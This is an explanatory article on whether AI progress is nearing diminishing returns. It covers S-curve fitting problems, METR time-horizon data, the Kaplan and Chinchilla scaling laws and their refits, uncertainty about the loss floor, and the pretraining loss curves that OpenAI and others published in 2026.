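# How far AI progress is from diminishing returns

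## What diminishing returns means and why a ceiling is hard to infer from early data

In economics, diminishing returns means that each additional unit of an input adds less output than the unit before it. In artificial intelligence, the inputs are mainly computing power, data and researchers' time, and the output is the ability of models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers have multiplied these inputs many times over since 2019, and for much of that time people have argued about whether the improvement is close to its end. The argument is muddled because the phrase covers several different claims, and because a growth curve that is about to flatten looks almost the same as one that is far from flattening.

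### How a language model improves

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer supplies a very large body of text and code, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program slightly adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more likely. After trillions of such steps comes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, such as mathematics problems, and the program adjusts it to favour the kinds of attempts that score well. Current models depend on both stages. OpenAI credits years of research on each in *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of a model from September 2026.

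The usual measure of pretraining is loss, the average error of the model's next-token predictions. For each token, the error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of about 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Here it is 4, which means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Some developers publish "log-perplexity", which is another name for loss. Lower loss is better, but no model can reach zero because text is partly unpredictable. The loss that would remain with unlimited resources is called the floor, and the rest is reducible loss.

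Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a training run uses. It grows with the size of the model and the amount of text, so it measures the size of the run in a single number.

When researchers plot reducible loss against training compute, the points follow a power law over a wide range. Under a power law, multiplying compute by a fixed factor always removes the same proportion of the remaining reducible loss. Suppose ten times the compute removes a tenth of it. As compute rises from 1 unit to 10, 100 and 1,000, reducible loss falls from 1 to 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. The step from 1 to 10 takes 9 extra units, and the step from 100 to 1,000 takes 900 for a smaller gain. On a chart with logarithmic axes, the same series makes a straight line. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* criticises the impression this gives in OpenAI's famous 2020 charts, where the models' inaccuracy seems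 to fall steadily with no diminishing returns because the axes hide how much extra compute each step takes.

An S-curve has a different shape, and its horizontal axis is usually time. Growth accelerates until an inflection point, then slows as the curve approaches a ceiling. The standard version is the logistic curve, which *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) gives as y′ = k(1 − y/L)y. Here y is the present level, y′ the speed at which it grows, k the initial growth rate and L the ceiling. While y is tiny compared with L, the bracket is nearly 1 and the curve is nearly exponential. As y approaches L, the bracket and growth both shrink towards zero.

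### Three claims under one name

Someone who says that AI faces diminishing returns may mean only that each further unit of input improves performance less than the last. This has been true for as long as scaling laws have existed, because returns diminish at every point on a power law. The economist Scott Sumner illustrated the idea with textbooks in Econlib's *the importance of diminishing returns*, a blog post from November 2024. A reader who has fully absorbed ten good books on economics and then reads a hundred more will not know ten times as much, and probably not even twice as much. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI scaling, replied in the comments that "there has never been a time in AI where the returns did not diminish." Gwern added that people in the field already knew this and had measured it in detail, and that developers had used those power laws to design their models.

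Progress can stay steady over time despite falling returns per unit of input, provided the input grows fast enough. If compute rose tenfold every two years, the reducible loss would fall by a tenth every two years under the power law above, but the cost would keep rising. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, interprets diminishing returns as this rising practical burden and concludes that progress can last only if hardware, algorithms and systems keep becoming more efficient.

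A shortfall, by contrast, occurs when gains are smaller than the fitted trend predicted for that amount of input. Gwern, in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, reserves the phrase "diminishing returns" for such results, which are worse than an extrapolation of the known power laws. A shortfall would be important evidence, but it is easy to misdiagnose. After press reports in late 2024 that new models had disappointed their makers, Gwern listed several possible explanations under Sumner's post, and only some of them count against the scaling law. A training run might have failed for technical reasons. A new model might have had only ten times the compute of its predecessor, whereas earlier generations had made jumps of about a hundred times, in which case the trend predicts a modest gain. Or the model might predict text as well as expected but do no better on tests of ability, or do better on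 the tests without impressing its users.

The strongest claim is that a ceiling is near, so no feasible amount of further input would yield much improvement. Neither falling returns nor a single result below expectations implies that a ceiling is near. The ceiling's height matters more than its existence, which hardly anyone disputes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that if growth levels off many orders of magnitude above its starting point, a model without a ceiling can still describe a very large range of capabilities before it fails.

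People can also mistake the limit of a test, or of one input, for the limit of the technology. In an older projection, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that raising a computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the pass rate of AI-written programs from about 65% to about 75%. It projected a pass rate of about 80% for $1 billion and only 90% for $1 trillion. The gains shrink, but a pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so it has to flatten near the top however capable the models become. CSET added that users had already beaten the projected figures by applying existing models more inventively.

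### Two ceilings with the same beginning

Could an observer at least see a ceiling coming? A small calculation shows why this is hard. Take two logistic curves that both start at 1 and would double every year if nothing held them back. One has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 1,000. The level after t years is L / (1 + (L − 1) × 2^(−t)), which gives these values:

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 1,000 | Higher curve ÷ lower curve |
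|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 16 | 13.9 | 15.8 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 32 | 24.4 | 31.0 | 1.27 |
| 6 | 64 | 39.3 | 60.2 | 1.53 |
| 7 | 128 | 56.4 | 113.6 | 2.01 |
| 8 | 256 | 72.1 | 204.0 | 2.83 |
| 9 | 512 | 83.8 | 338.9 | 4.04 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91.2 | 506.2 | 5.55 |

In year 2 the curves differ by only 3%, although their ceilings differ tenfold. How soon an observer can tell them apart depends on the measurement error. If a reading may be off by 10% in either direction, the two ranges stop overlapping just before year 5, when the lower curve has covered about a quarter of the distance to its ceiling. Measurements of AI are less precise. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, puts the historical error of its best-known measure at about a factor of two in either direction, and more for recent models. With a factor-of-two error, a single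 reading cannot reliably distinguish the curves until year 9, when the lower curve has been slowing for more than two years and is at 84% of its ceiling. A series of readings would work better, since some of the errors cancel.

The example still understates the difficulty, because the observer knows the growth rate in advance. In practice, the observer has to estimate it from the same data. A curve with a ceiling of 1,000 that starts at 1.05 and initially grows by 90% a year stays within 5% of the ceiling-100 curve at every yearly reading up to year 5. By year 7, it has reached 86, while the ceiling-100 curve has reached 56.

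The observer also does not know that the curve is logistic. Sandberg and colleagues describe a family of S-curves in which the braking begins only at half the ceiling. If the two curves had belonged to that family, they would have matched exactly until the level reached 50, and no number of error-free readings before then could have separated them. In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, Cook (2025) tried fitting only points to the left of the inflection and concluded that the procedure may fail outright or return very wide error ranges.

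Early fits also tend to underestimate the ceiling, putting the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the present level. Sandberg and colleagues found this pattern in forecasts of oil production. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world output would peak between 1985 and 2000, but it kept rising. A peer-reviewed forecast from July 2020 predicted that COVID-19 would peak that October with 14 million infections in all, and the true count passed ten times that number. Sandberg and colleagues advise treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that the slowdown begins early.

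### The same problem in AI data

METR measures AI progress by the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that a model completes half the time. Unlike a test score, it has no built-in maximum, so it is a fair measure in which to look for an S-curve. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's figures for 15 leading models and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. This gap is weaker evidence for the S-curve than it appears, because they chose their curve to minimise this error, whereas METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons, and both errors were calculated on data used to fit the curves. Ge and colleagues acknowledge both points, present the plateau as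 a plausible alternative, and accept that the data alone cannot rule out either shape.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR declines to fit a logistic curve because, as in the toy example, small changes in early data produce "wildly different asymptotes". A statistical reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, supports this. Four curve shapes, one of them with a ceiling, fitted the figures available in early 2026 about equally well. The plain exponential was projected to reach one-month tasks in September 2028 and an accelerating curve in November 2027, while the curve with a ceiling almost never reached them.

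Results from later models have counted against the early ceiling predicted by Ge and colleagues. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* shows that the next release did not fall on their curve, and ranks their paper first in a list of plateaus predicted too soon, ahead of forecasts that kept expecting solar power to level off. One release is weak evidence given METR's error bars. The second half of 2026 provided a better test, because a more elaborate version of their model agreed with METR's exponential until about July and diverged from it afterwards. On 20 November, METR published new results by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially on a test suite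 that now includes much longer tasks. Models do less well at work that requires judgment, and METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful. The predicted plateau has therefore not appeared on tasks where a program can check the answer, but the evidence against it is weaker for other tasks.

### When one curve flattens and the next begins

Even an obvious plateau may reflect the limits of a single method. The airspeed record, an example used by Astral Codex Ten, rose through three or four generations of engine. Each type of engine improved until it neared its limit, and then a better one replaced it. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), which models how firms adopt AI, similarly argues from the examples of electricity and computing that a single S-curve with a fixed ceiling will be too low when new waves of technology keep raising the ceiling.

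In the more elaborate version of their model, Ge and colleagues apply this idea by treating ability as the product of two S-curves. One is for the base model and the other is for reasoning, the skill of working through a problem at length, which developers began to train explicitly with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Their fit puts the inflection point of the base curve in November 2024, just after o1 appeared, and that of the reasoning curve in June 2026. They also prove that if three components each grow at the same rate, their product grows at three times that rate at first, about twice the rate once one component has saturated, the single rate once two have, and finally hardly at all. Successive S-curves therefore sustain exponential growth only if new ones keep arriving, and they may not arrive in time. For example, the airspeed record has stood since the last generation of engines reached about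 3,500 km/h, because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

For trends that nobody understands, Astral Codex Ten proposes a rule of thumb, that a trend will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. Counting from 2019, that gives AI roughly seven more years and a 22% chance of less than two. The rule uses nothing except the age of the trend, and the essay itself prefers an understanding of the process behind it. Sandberg and colleagues have a small demonstration of how much such knowledge helps. They repeatedly estimated a ceiling whose true value was 1 from five noisy early readings. The estimates averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. For AI, this means measuring the returns of each process that drives or limits improvement:

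- larger pretraining runs, and how far the loss still is from its floor
- the link between loss and ability, since a lower loss has value only if models become better at tasks
- reinforcement learning
- longer thinking, which spends more computing each time a model answers
- better algorithms and data, which cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, and the efficiency still left to gain
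- research itself, where each new improvement may take more effort to find than the last
- the supply of data, chips, electricity and money on which all the others draw

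## Scaling laws for training and the floor they assume

Researchers have measured the returns to larger pretraining runs for longer than the returns to any other source of AI progress. Two studies, from 2020 and 2022, supplied most of the formulas in the debate. Their models are tiny by current standards, so the individual results are mainly of historical interest, but the 2022 formula is still the usual starting point for predicting how much a larger run will improve a model.

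### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. The training datasets contained 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages linked on Reddit. As long as the other resources were plentiful, the loss was proportional to N^−0.076 for N parameters, D^−0.095 for D training tokens, and C^−0.050 for training compute C divided optimally between model size and data. Doubling the number of parameters therefore reduced the loss by about 5%. The compute trend held across eight orders of magnitude.

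These formulas contain no floor. Extended far enough, they predict a loss of zero, which Kaplan and colleagues knew was impossible. Their data showed no sign of levelling off, but they noticed a contradiction in their results. They recommended using most of any extra compute to train larger models, so ten times the compute meant 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the tokens. With data growing that slowly, the loss predicted from compute would eventually fall below the lowest loss possible with that amount of data. The two predictions crossed at roughly a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7, although the scale of the crossing could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Kaplan and colleagues speculated that by then models might have extracted all the reliable information in text.

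This conjecture depended on the advice to add data slowly, which Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind overturned in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They traced part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower it during a run, and the loss ends up lowest if the schedule matches the length of the run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their models, so their losses at shorter training lengths were higher than runs scheduled for those lengths would have given. Most of their models were also much smaller than those in the DeepMind study. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, at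 about 20 tokens per parameter.

To test whether a smaller model trained on more data would perform better, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters (70 billion against 280 billion) and more than four times the data (1.4 trillion tokens against 300 billion), and it beat Gopher on nearly every evaluation. Developers who had put their compute mainly into model size had got less from it than they could have. A curve drawn through their models would have understated the returns to compute, and a sceptic could easily have mistaken a shortage of data for the limit of scaling.

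### The formula and its correction

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a single formula to all their final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of pretraining. E is the floor, the loss of an ideal predictor that assigns text its true probabilities, which Hoffmann and colleagues identify with the entropy of natural text. The second term is a penalty for limited size, because even a perfectly trained model with N parameters cannot represent the ideal predictor. The third is a penalty for limited training, because the model is trained on only D tokens for a finite number of steps. A and B set the size of the two penalties, and α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

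The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI tried to reproduce them in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They did not have the original data, so they reconstructed 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. The 2022 constants fitted these points poorly. Hoffmann and colleagues later confirmed that they had averaged the errors of their fit instead of summing them, which made the fitting program stop before it reached the best answer. Rounding β from 0.2849, the value in the 2022 paper's source file, to 0.28 also worsened the fit, inflating the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset.

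The early stop also explained why the reported error margins were so narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that margins that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. Their own constants give an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with how DeepMind trained Chinchilla, while the 2022 constants give about 70.

### How much compute halves the reducible loss

The formula has separate exponents for parameters and data, but a developer with a budget wants to know the return on compute. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustments, so C ≈ 6ND. For a fixed C, more parameters mean fewer tokens. The loss is lowest where a small shift from one to the other no longer helps, and setting the derivative to zero gives

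αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Together with C ≈ 6ND, this means that the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). Substituting these back into the formula makes both penalties shrink at the same rate:

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

The exponent for compute is about half of α or β, because extra compute is split between a larger model and more data. To halve the reducible loss, a developer must multiply compute by 2^((α+β)/(αβ)). The table shows the results for the unrounded 2022 constants and for the 2024 refit.

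| | 2022 constants | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| E (floor) | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Exponent for compute | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Reducible loss left after 10 times the compute | 70% | 66% |
| Compute needed to halve the reducible loss | 88 times | 49 times |
| Predicted reducible loss of Chinchilla | 0.23 | 0.16 |

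With the rounded exponents from the 2022 paper, the 88 becomes 91. Correcting a fitting error nearly halved the estimated compute needed for the same progress, without any change to the models.

*On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (Succi, Coveney and Hansen, 2026) gives a much larger figure. It assumes an exponent of 0.1 and no floor, so halving the loss takes 2^10, or 1,024, times the resources. With the 2020 compute exponent of 0.050, the same calculation gives about a million. The 1,024 figure is larger than 88 or 49 mainly because it is for halving the whole loss, while the smaller figures are for halving only the reducible part. Under the 2022 constants, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.92, of which 1.69 is floor, so no amount of compute could halve it. Ten times the compute would remove 30% of Chinchilla's reducible loss but only about 3.5% of its total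 loss. Both percentages are correct, so how severe the diminishing returns appear depends largely on which one a writer reports.

### Why the loss might follow a power law

Kaplan and colleagues said they had no solid theoretical explanation for any of their laws. Several explanations have appeared since, and one of the simplest starts from the fact that a few things in language are very common and a great many are rare.

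*Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) treats text as an endless list of separate patterns ranked by frequency. The k-th pattern occurs with a frequency proportional to k^−z, where z is greater than 1, a distribution linguists call Zipf's law. It has a heavy tail, so the rare patterns together make up a substantial share of the text. A model learns the common patterns first, so at any moment a frontier in the list separates the patterns it has learned from those it hasn't. The reducible loss is the combined frequency of all the patterns beyond the frontier. If the frontier is at pattern k, this sum is proportional to k^−(z−1), which is already a power law.

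A pattern with frequency p appears about pD times in D samples, so a model is unlikely to see it until D reaches about 1/p. Under Zipf's law, the frontier's position is therefore proportional to D^(1/z), and the reducible loss falls as D^(−(z−1)/z). For model size N, Zou and colleagues assume that the number of patterns a model can hold grows as N^γ, where γ ≤ 1 measures how efficiently the architecture uses its parameters. The loss then falls as N^(−γ(z−1)).

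The refitted data exponent of 0.366 corresponds to a z of about 1.58. At that value, doubling the number of mastered patterns takes three times the data and removes a third of the reducible loss. The next doubling again takes three times as much data, because the patterns still missing are rarer than any the model has learned. Returns diminish throughout, but learning never stops because the list of patterns is endless.

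This calculation illustrates the theory but doesn't test it, because it takes z from the exponent that the theory is supposed to explain. The theory also assumes that patterns are independent and that models learn them strictly in order of frequency. A better test would predict the exponent from the text itself. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts it from how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as a model sees more of the preceding text, and how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them. Each follows a power law, and the predicted data exponent is half the ratio of the first exponent to the second.

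In both accounts the exponent depends on the data and is not a fixed property of neural networks. Zou and colleagues point out that pruning a dataset can thin its tail, which raises z and makes the loss fall faster. If they are right, a scaling law holds only for a particular dataset and training method, and a developer who improves either one gets a different curve.

### How well anyone knows the floor

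The floor matters more than any other constant for the question of a ceiling, because it determines how much loss is left to remove. It is also the hardest to estimate. Nobody has trained a model until its loss stopped falling, so every estimate relies on extending a fitted curve far beyond the data. The two fits in the table use the same formula and largely the same runs. Their floors differ by only 0.12, but that is enough to cut Chinchilla's predicted reducible loss by almost a third.

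Changing the formula moves the floor much further. The Chinchilla formula adds the two penalties, which implies that extra data is worth the same to a small model as to a large one. At Meta, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that this is wrong, and that growing both together lowers the loss by more than the sum allows. They raised the sum of the two penalties to a power k, which equals 1 in the Chinchilla formula:

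L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

On 134 runs of their own, the best k was 0.31, and the estimated floor fell from 1.75 to 1.14. On a public set of 404 runs, which uses a different scale for the loss, the floor fell from 0.45 to 0.03. The new formula also predicted loss better in most of their tests. For three of their own runs with about ten times the compute of any run in the fit, the Chinchilla formula's predictions were off by 5.2% on average and the new formula's by 0.7%. On the public data, the two formulas did about equally well for the runs furthest outside the fitted range.

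Videau and colleagues do not take the value of 0.03 to mean that text is almost perfectly predictable. A low k makes the reducible part of the loss fall more slowly at large scale, and over a limited range a slowly falling term looks much like a constant. The data therefore determine the total loss but not how much of it is reducible. This ambiguity also affects estimates of the compute needed to halve the reducible loss. For the team's own runs, the Chinchilla formula implies roughly 70 times the compute, and the new formula implies roughly 700 times. The new formula therefore implies that more of the loss can be removed, but that progress will be slower.

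Even when the formula is fixed, very different curves may fit the same data. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to four published sets of training runs in the standard way, then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. They extended these curves to 300 times the largest training compute in each set. The most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed in the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Some of this spread arose because the standard method missed the best possible fit by 2% to 180%. But in a simulated example, two curves within 1% of the best fit still differed by a factor of 75. A forecast that far beyond the data deserves little confidence if it uses one set of constants and reports no range.

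Ignatov (2026), in *A Differential Theory of Quality–Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection*, goes further and argues that a fitted floor does not measure the true floor. The theory covers curves of error against any resource, such as compute, model size or energy. It treats a task as a collection of items, each with its own chance of failure per attempt, and assumes that more of the resource allows more attempts. The error is the chance that every attempt at an item fails, averaged over all items. After only a hundred attempts, an item that fails 99.99% of the time will look impossible, and a fitted curve will count it as part of the floor. Ignatov compares this to a known problem in medical statistics, where a study that ends too soon cannot distinguish cured patients from those who will relapse later.

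The height of the fitted floor and the shape of the curve are mathematically a single quantity. Ignatov showed this by simulating curves whose true floor was zero and fitting the usual power law with a floor to them. Depending on the curve's shape, the fit attributed anywhere from 1% to 98% of the error to a floor that did not exist. Across 117 published curves, the median share attributed to the floor was 96%, but a curve with no floor can produce the same result. Those curves typically have only 11 points and measure failures on tasks, so the percentages do not carry over to a study of loss with hundreds of runs. However, the results from Meta show that the underlying problem also affects such studies.

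It is also somewhat unclear what determines the floor. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) defines it as the uncertainty about the output that remains once the input is known. By this definition, adding more of a document, a retrieved source or the result of a calculation to the input can lower the floor without any change to the model. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) goes further, arguing that for any finite collection of text the floor approaches zero as the model takes more of the preceding text into account. Almost any sufficiently long passage occurs only once in the collection, so it determines what comes next. But a model that exploited this would be memorising the collection, and new text would remain partly unpredictable.

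The type of text also matters. Chinchilla's loss was 0.34 bits per byte on code from GitHub and 1.11 on a set of mathematics problems. (Bits per byte measures loss in a way that does not depend on how a developer splits text into tokens.) The 2022 floor of 1.69 is therefore specific to one mixture of text, one method of splitting it into tokens and one context length.

The floor cannot be higher than the lowest loss a model has reached on the same text. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports that the lowest loss among the openly available models it considers is 0.638 bits per byte, reached by Kimi-K2-Base, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025. Extrapolating from public models gives a working floor of 0.593. If that is right, only about 7% of Kimi's loss could still be removed under the test conditions, which limited the context to 512 bytes.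 The study also repeats its calculations with the floor set at 0.638, which assumes that Kimi's loss cannot be reduced at all. Given the results above, the true floor could just as well be far below 0.593. A fitted floor is therefore poor evidence of how much further pretraining can reduce loss.

### The case that small exponents are unsustainable

Succi and colleagues think that where the floor lies doesn't affect their conclusion. They compare language models with numerical simulations, such as calculating airflow on a grid. A typical grid method has an exponent of 2, so halving its error takes only about 1.4 times the resources. Random sampling has an exponent of one half and needs four times the resources, which specialists already consider poor. Language models are far worse, with exponents between 0.05 and 0.1, and the researchers conclude that making them ever larger will lead to "energy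 burnout".

They anticipate the reply that these exponents are small only because the fit ignored the floor. They answer that even if the reducible part falls with an exponent of about one third, as in the Chinchilla law, the total loss still includes the floor, which does not fall, so the effective exponent of the total drops as the models grow. Even if the floor is only 1% of the starting loss, it exceeds the reducible part once the resource has grown about a millionfold. Their arithmetic is right. For Chinchilla, the 2022 constants give an effective compute exponent of about 0.02, lower than any exponent in the 2020 study.

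A low effective exponent is less clearly a sign of waste. Even a perfectly efficient learner would show one, because its total loss has to stop falling when nothing is left to learn. Kaplan and colleagues imagined adding a string of random tokens to every text in the test. No model can predict them, so every model's loss rises by the same amount and the effective exponent shrinks, even though the models are as capable as before. They suggested that the distance from the floor would be a more meaningful measure, and that even a small reduction in it could represent a large improvement in quality. Uncertainty about the floor limits this argument too, because nobody can measure the distance without knowing where the floor is.

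Succi and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect small exponents, based on earlier work by Sharma and Kaplan. That work treats a model as dividing the space of possible inputs into small cells and approximating the right answer within each. If the data vary in d independent ways, N cells have sides proportional to N^(−1/d). With a straight-line approximation in each cell, the squared error is proportional to the fourth power of the side, and so to N^(−4/d). Succi and colleagues put d at around 100 for language models, which gives an exponent of 0.04, and add that irregular data would lower the exponent further.

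This argument has two weaknesses. First, it measures error as the gap between the model and the right answer, which corresponds to the reducible loss, and the Chinchilla fits suggest that this loss falls with model size with an exponent of about 0.34. An exponent of 0.04 would match only if the true floor were far lower than those fits suggest. Second, the paper introduces 4/d as a lower bound on the exponent but then treats it as an upper bound, concluding that any data with d above 40 must have an exponent below 0.1.

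The more basic reply is that people pay for usefulness rather than low loss. Halving the error of a grid calculation makes it about twice as valuable to an engineer who needs that precision, but there is no such fixed relation between loss and usefulness. Gopher and Chinchilla used the same amount of training compute, and Chinchilla's loss on ordinary web pages was only 3.5% lower. On MMLU, a test of exam questions in 57 subjects, the share of wrong answers fell from 40% to 32%, a reduction of about a fifth. One pair of models cannot establish a general rule, but it shows that a small exponent for loss does not by itself imply a small return in ability. Whether scaling is sustainable depends on how much ability the next few percent reduction in loss will add, and on how fast the price of compute falls.

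## The loss curves that OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic have published

The scaling laws described so far come from models trained for research. Developers of the leading commercial models kept their pretraining losses secret, so it was much harder to find out whether pretraining was still improving those models. Outsiders judged by what the companies released, and from late 2024 many concluded that pretraining had stalled. In November and December 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic published loss curves that go back as far as 2022. The curves confirm that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved for almost three years, but they rule out the explanation that pretraining had reached its limit.

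### The reports of a wall

In June 2024, Anthropic released a mid-sized model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and promised a smaller one, Haiku, and a larger one, Opus, by the end of the year. It released Haiku but never Opus. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* connected this with reports of disappointing large training runs for OpenAI's Orion model and a new version of Google's Gemini. For about a year, the leading developers had released smaller models that performed surprisingly well, but no bigger models that were dramatically better. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, disputed the pessimistic interpretation, reporting that Claude 3.5 Opus had trained well and that Anthropic had kept it in-house to help improve Sonnet.

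OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 to a poor reception. OpenAI thought it was probably the largest model in the world, but it was expensive to use and did worse than other models on several tests. In the same week, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cost only tens of millions of dollars to train and came close to GPT-4.5 even with its reasoning switched off. But Transformer's *Is AI progress slowing down?* pointed out that GPT-4.5 was much better than GPT-4. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions on which guessing scores 25%, the original GPT-4 scored 31%, GPT-4o 49% and GPT-4.5 69%. Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, said GPT-4.5 had met the company's expectations.

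If Chen was right, GPT-4.5 was in line with the trend. It looked weak because developers had meanwhile found a more efficient way to improve models, by training them to reason. Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI executive, argued that since o1 beat GPT-4.5 on most problems, pretraining "isn't the optimal place to spend compute in 2025". He expected pretraining to become worthwhile again once the easy gains in reasoning ran out. Differences in method also made large runs look bad. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, used about ten times as much training compute as the best rival models but was only somewhat better. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI attributed this to xAI's less efficient algorithms.

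OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Epoch AI estimated that it took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. Until then, each new generation of GPT had used far more than the last, so the drop looked like a sign that pretraining was reaching diminishing returns. A shortage of chips could also explain it. A developer has to run a model for its customers as well as train it, and a very large model needs servers whose linked chips have enough memory to hold it. Models with several trillion parameters probably became practical only in late 2025, and then only for Google and Anthropic. OpenAI had to wait for enough new Nvidia servers to arrive during 2026.

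If scarce chips and cheaper gains elsewhere had held pretraining back, loss would start to fall again once the chips arrived and developers returned to larger runs. If pretraining had reached a limit, extra chips would do little to reduce loss.

### OpenAI's figures

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5 in an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI measured the losses on a fixed snapshot of its own code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that the company holds this code out for the purpose. The figures are for base models, which have only been through pretraining, so they leave out whatever reinforcement learning adds.

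The table gives the log-perplexity of eight OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, and a Microsoft model tested on the same code. The values for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 appear in the essay, and the other OpenAI values appear in 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the companies' charts.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
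| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | about 0.904 | 2.47 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 2.46 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 2.40 |
| MAI-2 Base (Microsoft) | 0.819 | 2.27 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| OpenAI's internal model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 |

The loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but by less than 0.01 from GPT-4 to o3, two years later. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, even GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, was little better on this measure. OpenAI's models became far more capable in those years, but nearly all of the improvement came from later stages of training.

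GPT-4.5 is the exception in the flat stretch. It did more than any other model to convince people that pretraining had stalled, yet its loss was the lowest OpenAI had reached, and no OpenAI release matched it until about GPT-5.5, in 2026. So a larger run still lowered the loss in early 2025. But OpenAI mostly chose to release models that were cheaper to run, which is progress that a chart of loss against time doesn't show. GPT-4o, for example, cost customers much less than GPT-4 and predicted code slightly better.

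The loss then fell steeply in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until a break in February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. At the earlier rate, nine months of the recent progress would have taken more than five years. The factor of seven is uncertain, and METR's range is about 4 to 10. The earlier rate is an average of a quick fall up to GPT-4 and a long period in which the loss hardly fell. The fit leaves out the internal model, whose loss is a further 0.029 below that of GPT-6.2 Astra.

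In a footnote, OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and in smaller part to the automation of research. It adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

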